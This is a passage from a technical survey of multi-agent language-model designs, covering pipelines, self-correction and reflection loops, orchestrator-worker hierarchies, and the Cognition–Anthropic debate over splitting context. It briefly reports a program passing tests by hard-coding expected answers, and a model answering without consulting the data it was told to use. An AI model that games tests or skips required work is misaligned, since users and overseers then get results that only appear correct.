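A developer also has to decide how much context each stage receives. By default, each agent in Microsoft's framework receives the previous agent's full conversation, including that agent's input. Setting `chain_only_agent_responses=True` passes on only that agent's response. Microsoft recommends this for jobs such as translation, where earlier turns might distract the agent.

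Passing each stage only the previous stage's output keeps prompts short, but later stages cannot recover a detail that an earlier one left out. Passing the full history keeps those details available but uses more tokens. In a five-stage pipeline where the request and each output are 1,000 tokens long, the agents read 5,000 tokens in total with only the last output and 15,000 with the full history. A compromise is to give every stage the original request plus the last output, which comes to 9,000 tokens.

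More context can also make the work worse. In the E2EDev tests, Liu, Huang and colleagues found that irrelevant material in the prompt made code less consistent. For example, MapCoder, another multi-agent system, gave its coding agent earlier projects that had little in common with the task except that they were web applications. Too little context also did harm. ChatDev's coding agent received general guidance without the detailed analysis of requirements, and it left out many required features. Both systems repeat the original requirements in later prompts, which helped preserve some finer details.

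Pipelines often shorten the history by summarising it, but each summary can lose more information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured knowledge loss in chains of agents that worked out facts from evidence and left notes for their successors. All six models lost knowledge along the chain, and most of the loss seems to come from summarising a summary, which suggests that later stages should have access to the original evidence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, found that a summary can also turn a firm requirement into a caveat, and that an explicit status field preserves the requirement.

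Such losses still occur in recent systems. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examined a similar handoff, in which an orchestrator delegates coding work to a subagent. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had the names of the input and output fields the program needed but never passed them all on. On regulatory compliance tasks, these builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Harder tasks may account for part of that difference. The count of 29 is a minimum because it covers only field names and excludes cases where the orchestrator passed them on too late.

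### Variants, and tasks that break the order

Few practical pipelines follow a single fixed sequence. A branch sends a task down one of several paths depending on a condition, such as whether a document is in English. In routing, a model or a program picks the path, as in Weber's copilot example. Stages that don't need each other's output can run in parallel. Microsoft's framework supports such designs through a lower layer where developers define the graph of steps and connections themselves.

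A pipeline can also return to an earlier stage. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (He, Treude and Lo, 2024), a review of 71 studies, describes a typical sequence in which a programmer writes code, a reviewer or tester evaluates it, and the programmer revises it. Such loops need a limit, like MetaGPT's three retries. They also need to return to the stage that caused the error, because sending code back to the coder won't fix a mistake in the plan.

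A fixed order suits work whose steps the developer knows in advance and in which each agent can finish in one pass with the input it receives. Microsoft's examples include document review and data processing. Ideally, a program can easily check each step's result, as it can with the ridership percentage.

A fixed order fails when an agent needs to ask the user a question, needs information from another specialist, or finds that the request should go to a different agent. Microsoft recommends letting the agents decide who acts next in those cases. Building a whole application often raises these problems, because a coder may discover only while programming that the plan leaves out a case, and a strict pipeline gives it no way to ask the planner.

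## Reflection: drafting, criticising and revising

Reflection makes sending work back the normal case: an agent drafts an output, a critic looks for faults, and the agent revises until some rule ends the loop. As an algorithm:

1. **Draft.** Give the model the task $x$ and keep its output as $y_0$.
2. **Criticise.** Obtain feedback $f_t$ on the current draft $y_t$.
3. **Stop or continue.** If the feedback reports no faults, or the loop has reached its limit, return $y_t$.
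4. **Revise.** Give the model the task, the draft and the feedback, keep the new output as $y_{t+1}$, and go back to step 2.

In the newspaper example, a critic could object to the ridership figure only if it had seen the footnote. The designs therefore differ mainly in where the criticism comes from: the model that wrote the draft, the same model with a memory of failed attempts, another agent, or an external verifier such as a test suite.

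### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Many later studies start from two designs published in March 2023. One of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), used one model to draft, criticise and revise, with a separate prompt for each job. The prompts contained examples of feedback that picked out a specific phrase and proposed a specific change. The loop ran for at most four rounds, and each revision prompt included all the earlier drafts and criticisms so that the model could avoid repeating a mistake. The critic's prompt contained only the task and the latest draft, so the critic counts as a second agent by the shared-history test, even though it ran on the same model.

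With GPT-4, the gains varied greatly by task:

| Task | Measure | First draft | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | Preferred output | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Writing a sentence with up to 30 given concepts | Coverage | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making code run faster | Programs optimised | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Grade-school maths | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The maths score barely changed because the critic rarely found anything wrong. When ChatGPT was the critic, its feedback on 94 per cent of the maths answers was "everything looks good".

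Some of the larger gains from revision may come from weak first drafts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that the feedback prompt in the 30-concept task described the requirements more fully than the first prompt. When they moved that information into the first prompt, a single draft scored 81.8 per cent, and running the Self-Refine loop on top lowered the score to 75.1. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) repeated part of the original experiment and had the same model score each successive draft. On some tasks, including dialogue, the scores did not rise steadily.

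*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator judges the attempt. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. In a text-based household game, for example, an agent failed to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It noted that it should have found the lamp first, recorded where the lamp was, and succeeded on the second try. Over repeated trials, Reflexion agents completed 130 of the game's 134 tasks. On HumanEval, the method raised GPT-4's score from 80 to 91 per cent, using tests the model wrote itself to judge its attempts.

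A smaller experiment examined the effects of the tests and the written reflections separately. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60 per cent. It solved 52 per cent with reflections but no tests, 60 per cent with tests but no reflections, and 68 per cent with both. Eight points is only four problems, so the ordering is suggestive at best. It is consistent with the maths result from Self-Refine, in that the loop had little basis for improving answers without a way to tell right from wrong.

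### Other agents and outside checks

Anthropic's generator-verifier pattern assigns the criticism to a second agent. In Anthropic's example, one agent drafts a reply to a customer, and the verifier checks that the reply matches the company's product information and deals with every issue the customer raised. If the draft places a feature in the wrong pricing tier, the verifier can point to that error. The verifier is useful here because it has explicit criteria and a source to check the draft against.

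An external verifier can be ordinary software. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models turned reasoning problems into logic programs that a solver can run. Average accuracy was 54.6 per cent with no revisions and 78.0 per cent when the models could correct their programs.

A model can fail to correct an error even when it receives good feedback. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for using tools under complex constraints, gave models detailed feedback on their errors. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 per cent of its errors, the highest share of any model tested, while OpenAI's o3 corrected 19 per cent.

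### The dispute over self-correction

Huang and colleagues asked whether a model can improve its reasoning without outside information, which they call intrinsic self-correction. They also reran the loop as some earlier studies had, stopping as soon as an answer matched the correct one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and task | First answer | One round | Two rounds | Loop stopped by the correct answer |
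|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column shows how a favourable result can arise. If the program has the correct answers and asks the model to revise only wrong responses, accuracy can't fall. Reflexion's question-answering experiment used correct answers in this way, but a deployed system doesn't have them.

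The prompt probably caused part of the collapse on common-sense questions. The wrong options in that test are often plausible, and asking a model to review its answer can push it towards another option. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared five wordings of the request on yes-or-no reading questions. Average accuracy across 11 models fell with all five wordings, and least with the neutral one.

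Results for newer models are less bleak, but they don't show that unaided revision is reliable. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems in fields from law to mathematics. An answer passed only if it met every item on its checklist. After up to five turns of unaided revision, the share of passing answers had changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. GPT-5 rose from 27.5 to 29.1 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5 to 31.3. Some changes within single fields were larger, such as Claude Opus 4.1's gain of 7.8 points in law.

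The models did much better when told which checklist items they had missed, with Claude Opus 4.1 rising from 18.7 to 98.4 per cent. Ordinary feedback would help less, because Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, and an item can give away part of the solution. Even so, the models could clearly use criticism that they could not produce themselves.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, found that on multiple-choice maths questions, a model's second answer was about as accurate as a fresh attempt. The models showed some ability to detect their errors, revising wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones, but they often replaced one wrong answer with another. Telling them whether the first answer was right raised accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided revision, and much of that gain came from leaving right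 answers alone. When told an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 corrected it 41 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 405B only 17 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random among the three remaining options.

There is also substantial evidence that a second pass can help. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. A second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task but raised it in most of the others, sometimes by a lot. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on grade-school maths, though its first-pass score was only 17.4 per cent, possibly because the first prompt left it too little room to reason. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started much higher and gained 6.5 points on the same problems. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) also reports gains, most consistently on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such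 as those with explicit constraints.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-correction. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that the models often corrected them before finishing the same response. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and do much of their checking during that process. This leaves fewer errors for a separate revision step to find, which may be why *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports only marginal gains for such models. In Lee and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned less when revising, using 70 per cent fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn.

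The claim in Huang and colleagues' title is therefore too strong for current models, but their practical warning still holds. An extra pass with no new information may improve or worsen the answer, depending on the model, the task and the prompt. Lee's and Tao's teams tested no models newer than the GPT-5 series, and later ones may do better.

### When a revision raises accuracy

Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right before a revision. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right, and $b$ the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy afterwards is

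$$p' = p + (1-p)\,a - p\,b.$$

The revision does harm when the losses exceed the gains, $pb > (1-p)a$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With $p = 0.70$, $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.10$, the revision is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. But there are more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so accuracy falls slightly, to $0.70 + 0.06 - 0.07 = 0.69$. If a verifier blocks most of the harmful changes and cuts $b$ to 0.02, accuracy rises to $0.70 + 0.06 - 0.014 = 0.746$. The threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.91.

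In Zhang's data, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35 per cent of its wrong answers to the yes-or-no questions and changed only 5.4 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy if the model starts above about 0.87. It started at 0.89 and lost 1.1 percentage points.

The more accurate a model's first answers are, the more reliable revision must be to improve them. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that at 75 per cent accuracy, the share of wrong answers corrected ($a$) must be more than three times the share of right answers spoiled ($b$) for revision to raise accuracy, and at 95 per cent more than 19 times. Strong models' errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their own errors as a stronger model did.

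The threshold comes from *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which states it for rounds of communication in which several agents revise after reading each other's answers. The proof assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every agent and in every round, that they do not depend on how many of the other agents are right, and that $0 < a + b \le 1$. These assumptions matter for predicting further rounds. For a single revision, the formula is simple arithmetic and holds without them, provided that $a$ and $b$ are the observed rates.

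Under these assumptions, accuracy moves closer to $a/(a+b)$ with every round, wherever it started. In the first example it falls from 0.70 to 0.69, then 0.683, and levels off at 0.667. With the verifier it climbs towards 0.91. This is probably too optimistic, because revision fixes the easy errors first and $a$ should shrink as the hard ones remain. Tao and colleagues ran up to five passes and found almost no further gain after the first revision.

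A verifier also makes mistakes. If it rejects 10 per cent of the good changes, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's condition implies that revision still helps in the example above as long as the verifier accepts fewer than 77 per cent of the harmful changes, which almost any real check would manage. If the model starts at 95 per cent accuracy with the same $a$ and $b$, the limit drops to about 9 per cent.

### When to stop

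The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, such as the four used in Self-Refine. This limits the cost but ignores the quality of the draft. Letting the model decide when to stop is cheaper on easy tasks, but it relies on the same judgement that missed the errors. In Lee and colleagues' tests, most models stopped around the third or fourth turn on average, even though the best of them passed less than a third of the problems.

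A loop can also stop when the drafts stop changing, as ChatDev's does, but the final draft may still be wrong, or the drafts may never settle. *CyberCorrect* (2026) applies ideas from control engineering. Its loop ends when errors stop falling or the answer swings back and forth, and it restores an earlier version if a change made things worse. These rules reduced the share of corrections that did damage from 22.7 per cent under naive retrying to 8.2 per cent. Self-Refine normally returns the last draft, even if an earlier one was better. Anthropic recommends a limit on rounds with a fallback, such as passing the case to a person or returning the best attempt with caveats.

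Another option is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a small classifier to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5 7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0. For another Qwen model on a causal-reasoning test, revising selectively left accuracy at 56.1 per cent, although revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7. These results are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm for every model that the training and test examples were separate.

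Token use and delay are reasons to stop early. Suppose the task takes 500 tokens, each draft 1,000 and each criticism 300. In Self-Refine, the critic reads 1,500 tokens in every round, but the revision prompt grows because it includes all earlier drafts and criticisms. Leaving aside instructions and examples, the model reads 3,300 tokens in the first round and 1,300 more in each round after that, reaching 7,200 in the fourth. Reflexion limits this growth by keeping only its last one to three reflections. Each round also adds two calls that have to run in sequence, while the benefit shrinks. On the 30-concept task, the first three rounds added 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points, averaged over three models.

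### Critics with the author's blind spots, and tests that wrong answers pass

A critic that uses the same model as the author may share its misunderstandings, but using a different model doesn't necessarily solve this. When Tao and colleagues had models revise one another's ratings of film reviews, the revisions nearly always made the ratings worse. On maths questions, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five models, improved most of the others' answers.

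An experiment by Reitich suggests that such gains can come from the stronger model's ability rather than from the exchange. He gave one small model another's worked solution and had it solve the same arithmetic problem again. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent when it read solutions by Llama 3.2, but using Llama alone would have given nearly the same result, 83.8 per cent. When Llama read Mistral's solutions, its accuracy fell to 67.4 per cent.

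A verifier can also fail by accepting an output that meets its criteria without doing the job. Anthropic warns that an agent told to check whether an output is good, but given no further criteria, will approve almost anything. Tests are stricter, but a program can pass them all and still be wrong on inputs they leave out. It can even pass by hard-coding the expected answer for each tested input.

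Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, from 80.1 to 77.1 per cent. Errors in the model's own tests were probably the main reason. Of the programs that passed these tests, 16.3 per cent were wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval, and the loop submitted them without further revision. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59 per cent were correct, so the loop often tried to repair code that worked.

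It is safer to take the tests from the user's requirements than from the author's interpretation of them, and to keep some of the tests out of the author's prompt.

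## Hierarchical structures: an orchestrator and its workers

In a hierarchical structure, an orchestrator decides the order of steps during the task, whereas pipelines and reflection loops mostly follow an order the developer set in advance. The orchestrator also judges when its workers' results are good enough.

### One run, from plan to answer

Suppose the newspaper's draft now claims that bus ridership grew faster in its own city than in three comparable ones. The orchestrator first determines that it needs ridership figures for two years in four cities, counted the same way. It then writes instructions for four workers, one per city. Each worker must find the bus operator's own figures for the last two calendar years, note any change in the counting method, and return a record in a set format. The four searches don't depend on one another, so the software can start all the workers at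 once.

Three workers return complete records. The fourth finds only figures for financial years, which run from April to March. The orchestrator has to detect the mismatch and replan, perhaps by sending a worker to look for monthly figures. Once it has four comparable pairs, it calculates the growth rates and writes the answer.

For the orchestrator, starting a worker can be just another tool call, with the worker's report as the result.

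Magentic-One, a system that Microsoft researchers released in 2024, tracks each run in two documents, a task ledger and a progress ledger. The task ledger holds the facts the user supplied, the facts to look up or work out, educated guesses, and a plan. After each worker's turn, the orchestrator records in the progress ledger whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do. If the team stalls for several turns, the orchestrator revises the facts and guesses in the task ledger and writes a new plan. Magentic-One runs one worker at a time, so its advantage has to come from specialised workers and better planning rather than speed.

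### Anthropic's research system

The best-known parallel design is the research feature that Anthropic added to its Claude assistant in 2025. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the work and saves the plan outside its context window, because the software truncates the window after 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents with separate research tasks. Each subagent searches the web, evaluates the results and returns a condensed report. The lead agent combines these reports and either starts more subagents or stops. A separate citation agent then matches the claims in the combined report to their sources.

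In Anthropic's own evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. This is presumably a relative improvement, so the success rate could have risen from 10 to 19 per cent or from 50 to 95. The team did best on tasks that split into many independent searches. One such task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

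The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If the tasks are similar, a team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. The 90.2 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the gain came from coordination.

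In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the system, Willison (2025) quotes a reduction in research time of up to 90 per cent for complex queries. That figure combines the effects of the lead agent starting three to five subagents at once and each subagent using three or more tools at once. A single agent can also call several tools in parallel, so only part of the saving required more agents.

### Parallel time and clean context windows

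An orchestrator can save time by running workers in parallel, and it can give each worker a context window free of the others' material.

The time is easy to calculate. Four independent subtasks of ten minutes each take one agent 40 minutes. If an orchestrator plans for one minute, starts four workers together and spends two minutes combining their reports, the user waits

$$1 + 10 + 2 = 13 \text{ minutes.}$$

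The total work is slightly higher, at 43 minutes. If one of the subtasks needs another's result, the wait is 23 minutes. If the framework runs the workers one after another, the wait is also 43 minutes, longer than with a single agent. Anthropic warns about this last case, which adds the token costs of several agents without any gain in speed.

The time saved by adding workers is also limited. Even if the developer could divide the 40 minutes of work among any number of agents, planning the work and combining the reports would still take three minutes, and probably longer as the number of reports grows.

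The second benefit, often called context isolation, applies even when the workers run one at a time. Suppose each of the four workers reads 60,000 tokens of web pages and returns a report of 1,000. A single agent that kept everything would accumulate 240,000 tokens, more than the research system's window could hold. The orchestrator reads only 4,000 tokens of reports, and each worker's prompt contains documents about only its own city.

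In *OrchBench*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) examined how this benefit depends on the size of the window. They represented each task as a graph of subtasks, with links showing which subtasks need which results. A model then wrote a plan that assigned the subtasks to agents and stated how much of each result to pass on. A simulator followed the plan without running any workers and calculated a quality score from 0 to 1, lowering it whenever an agent had to compress its context or didn't receive a result it needed.

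On the same 50 workflows, the average quality was:

| Context limit per agent (tokens) | Single agent | Multi-agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.423 | 0.725 | +0.302 |
| 32,000 | 0.649 | 0.821 | +0.172 |
| 64,000 | 0.792 | 0.852 | +0.060 |
| 128,000 | 0.852 | 0.859 | +0.007 |

With a 128,000-token window, the single agent scored higher on workflows with 10, 20 and 50 subtasks. The multi-agent average was still slightly higher, presumably because of larger workflows. The outcome depends on the size of the work relative to the window, so 128,000 tokens is not a general threshold.

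The direction of this result follows partly from the simulator's rule that compression lowers quality. Across six models, the simulator's scores correlated at 0.82 with the quality of the models' work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But six models are few, and leaving out one of them gave correlations from 0.42 to 0.95, depending on the model. The simulated times did not predict real times at all, so OrchBench is better evidence about context than about speed.

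### Trained orchestrators and nested hierarchies

Most orchestrators rely on a general-purpose model and a carefully written prompt. In early 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI instead trained its Kimi K2.5 model to delegate, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The workers' model stayed fixed while the orchestrator learned when to split a task and what to assign. Early on, training also rewarded it for starting workers in parallel, because an orchestrator can otherwise learn to do everything in sequence. Moonshot reported "agent swarms" of up to 100 workers that finished tasks up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, though this is the developer's own best-case figure.

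A model that can start many workers may still plan poorly for them. Kimi K2.6, a later model in the series, had the lowest overall score of nine planners on OrchBench's workflows of 100 subtasks. Its plans left out an average of 13 transfers of information that workers needed. OrchBench used its own plan format, so Kimi K2.6 might do better in the system Moonshot built for it.

Workers can also have workers of their own. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* describes nested hierarchies in which the top supervisor deals only with the leader of each group and receives no information about any further delegation. With five leaders and five workers under each, the system has 25 workers, but no agent has to read more than five reports.

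Nesting adds a layer of summaries, and details can be lost there just as they can in a pipeline. It can also multiply an orchestrator's misjudgements. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, and if each of those could start 50 more, the cost would grow very quickly. A cap on depth, which Wei found in the code of several projects, prevents this.

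### What delegation can lose

A worker has only the information that its instructions and tools provide. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", according to a passage quoted in LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025). One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic responded by giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Writing these instructions takes tokens and time, which is one reason delegation is rarely worthwhile for small jobs.

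Information can also get lost between workers. In the bus example, the worker for one city might discover that a national regulator changed the counting method for every operator. The other three workers need to know this, but they will learn it only if the first worker reports it and the orchestrator recognises that it affects them and passes it on in new instructions. Anthropic warns that details often disappear after several such handoffs.

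OrchBench suggests that this problem grows with the size of the workflow. With 10 subtasks, every planner averaged at most 0.43 missing transfers. With 100, the averages ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.7 for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini. At 1,000 subtasks, Gemini's plans included every necessary transfer, while those of Claude Opus 4.8 included only 44 per cent. The failure is therefore not inherent to large hierarchies, at least at the planning stage. Results in real runs also improved when Ren and colleagues used the simulator to find the missing transfers.

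The number of agents mattered much less. Raising the maximum from 16 to 64 more than doubled the number that planners used but barely changed the scores.

The system also depends on one agent, the orchestrator. If it misreads the request, all the workers may competently do the wrong thing, and if it stops, the whole system stops. Its context window can fill up with the workers' reports, and it adds delay. Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a retailer's chatbot that used to send each question to one specialised agent. When the developers replaced this router with a coordinator that could consult several agents, early tests showed a notable delay even with two agents. Planning contributed significantly to the delay, in addition to the calls to the agents. The tests used unoptimised prompts, and Microsoft gives no timings. Agha and Miqdad also found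 a bottleneck at the supervisor in their experiment.

### Cognition's argument against splitting context

In June 2025, as Anthropic was presenting its research system, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". The post rested on two principles, which *Context Engineering* (2025) reproduces. The first is to share full agent traces (the complete record of what an agent has read and done), not just individual messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

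In a session summarised in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, explained the company's reasoning. For example, an orchestrator might split the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two workers. One builds a background that looks like a Mario game, and the other draws a bird that fits neither game. Both followed their instructions, but the instructions left out what they needed to make their parts match.

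Giving both workers the orchestrator's full history would help, but while working in parallel, each would still make choices about style, program structure or software libraries that the other can't see. An orchestrator can't list all these choices in advance, because many arise only during the work. Yan therefore preferred agents that work one after another, each with the full record of what came before. That record eventually outgrows the context window, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it.

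Yan did accept subagents that only read, such as those that search a large code base and report back. Two searches can return conflicting information, which the main agent then has to resolve, but they don't produce incompatible code.

Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, a reply from a rival company, called the Flappy Bird example a straw man. It argued that in a well-designed system, an orchestrator keeps the overall context and aligns the workers with it. This answers only part of the objection, because Yan's example already had a main agent, but its knowledge didn't reach the workers, or the workers made decisions it hadn't foreseen. Cosine's argument works better for jobs where the orchestrator can settle the shared decisions first, such as the game's dimensions and art style.

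LangChain, which develops agent software, thought the two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles implied. Agents can read in parallel much more easily than they can write in parallel. Anthropic's subagents mostly read, and a single agent writes the final report. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks had fewer parts suitable for parallel work than research did, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. The companies therefore disagreed mainly about tasks whose parts have to fit together.

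Cognition later changed its product so that a main Devin can divide a large task among several others, each in its own virtual machine, then resolve conflicts and compile the results. *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins* presents this as a way to isolate context. Cognition says that when one agent handles too much in a single session, context accumulates and the quality of each subtask suffers.

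This was a partial change of position. According to gu-log, a blog that summarised Yan's follow-up ten months after the original post, he still held that writing should stay "single-threaded", with other agents contributing intelligence instead of actions. Among other patterns, he endorsed a reviewer that starts with a clean context, which found about two bugs per proposed code change. The managed Devins do edit and test code at the same time, so the rule probably applies to the shared version of the program, which one coordinator controls. Separate machines stop agents from overwriting one another, but the agents can still make incompatible decisions that conflict when someone combines the work.

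### Coding in separate workspaces

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested a system that deals with that conflict explicitly. A manager agent maps the dependencies between parts of a program and assigns each part only when everything it depends on is finished. Each "engineer" agent edits its own copy of the code, runs the relevant tests, and submits its changes, which the manager merges into the main version. If two submissions conflict, the engineer that submitted later has to update its copy and fix the problem.

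They compared this team with a single agent on the same framework. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce a research paper, and in Commit0-Lite they write Python libraries that must pass existing tests. The last two columns show the team's running time and cost as multiples of the single agent's.

| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | Team | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 1.2× | 2.0× |
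| PaperBench | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 1.2× | 2.4× |
| PaperBench | GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| Commit0-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 2.3× | 4.3× |
| Commit0-Lite | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 2.5× | 2.8× |
| Commit0-Lite | GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 1.6× | 2.9× |

The team scored higher every time, which counts against the strong form of Cognition's argument. But the gains in the paper's abstract, 25.6 and 14.7 percentage points, both come from MiniMax, the model that improved most. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was about six points on each benchmark.

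The team was also slower in all six comparisons, even though its engineers worked in parallel. The agents merged their changes one at a time and had to run tests before each submission. They also did more work overall. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team averaged 168 loop iterations on PaperBench and 313 on Commit0-Lite, compared with 67 and 85 for the single agent.

Geng and Neubig doubled the single agent's limit from 100 iterations to 200 to test whether a longer run would help. Scores barely rose, and sometimes fell. This is weaker evidence for coordination than it seems. Runs averaged 67 iterations, so many ended before reaching the lower limit, and raising the limit doesn't extend a run that ends because the agent declares the task finished.

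The separate workspaces mattered. When the engineers shared one workspace and were only instructed not to interfere with one another's work, the PaperBench score fell to 55.5, below that of the single agent. On Commit0-Lite, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four.

The manager's choices had an even larger effect in one case. Two runs of the same team on a library called minitorch passed 8.7 and 34.3 per cent of the tests, while the single agent passed 17.4 per cent. In the better run, the manager assigned a worker to a file that much of the library depends on, which it never did in the worse run.

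Geng and Neubig recommend using a team from the start instead of trying a single agent first, because doing both costs nearly as much as the two runs added together. But their calculation includes the cost of both runs for every task. A developer with reliable tests could limit the team to tasks that the single agent had failed, which would reduce the total cost.

### When orchestration changes how an agent works

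In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the effect of the structure from that of the extra work. They gave seven models 1,514 questions whose answers were spread over files, databases, documents and the web. In one version, a single agent had all the tools. In the orchestrated version, a planner without tools assigned subtasks to specialists, and a verifier accepted their results or sent them back.

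The effect depended on how each model behaved when it worked alone:

| Behaviour alone | Models | Change in accuracy (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often answers without looking at the data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | +22.8 | 4.0× |
| Looks, but gives up too early | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 | 2.3× |
| Investigates thoroughly | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 | 1.7× |

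GPT-5.5 answered 54 per cent of the questions without using any tool, despite instructions in its prompt to compute answers from the data. GPT-5.5 and Gemini started at similar accuracy, 21 and 25 per cent, but orchestration added 35 points for GPT-5.5 and less than one for Gemini, so a model's initial weakness doesn't explain how much orchestration helps it.

To test whether extra effort explained the gain, the researchers required single GPT-5.5 agents to act before answering, or to make as many calls as the orchestrated system. These changes closed at most 37 per cent of the gap, because the agent would run one action and then repeat its earlier answer. In this case, the structure contributed something that more calls did not, since a planner asked for evidence and the specialists had to return it. Another single-agent design, such as a program that rejects answers without supporting data,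 might do as well.

The same structure harmed the models that already investigated. It usually reached every source needed, but the verifier approved 87 per cent of these models' wrong answers, and they expressed uncertainty much less often than when they worked alone. The verifier could also be too strict. One question was whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. GPT-6 Astra alone answered correctly in four calls. With orchestration, the verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that it could not determine the answer.

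A smaller experiment also found fewer correct answers when the developer added orchestration to a system that already had some. In *ChromaFlow*, Mittal (2026) tested an agent system with a central controller on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The original version answered 29 correctly. A version with more planning and more attempts to recover from errors answered 27 correctly, while its estimated cost rose from $197 to $232 and logged program errors rose from 62 to 141.

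The fall in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Six answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in four. A later version with stricter controls answered 30 correctly. The increase in errors and cost is more convincing, although it comes from a single run of each version. Mittal recommends extra planning only for questions that need it, and not retrying after errors that will recur, such as a missing file.

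## Group chat, handoffs and shared workspaces

In a hierarchy, a worker has little context beyond what the orchestrator passes on. Other structures let agents interact more directly. In a group chat they share a conversation, in a handoff system they pass control of the task to one another, and in a shared workspace they read from and write to a common store.

### AutoGen's loop

Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *AutoGen*, described an open-source framework in which agents cooperate by exchanging messages. Its group chat runs as follows:

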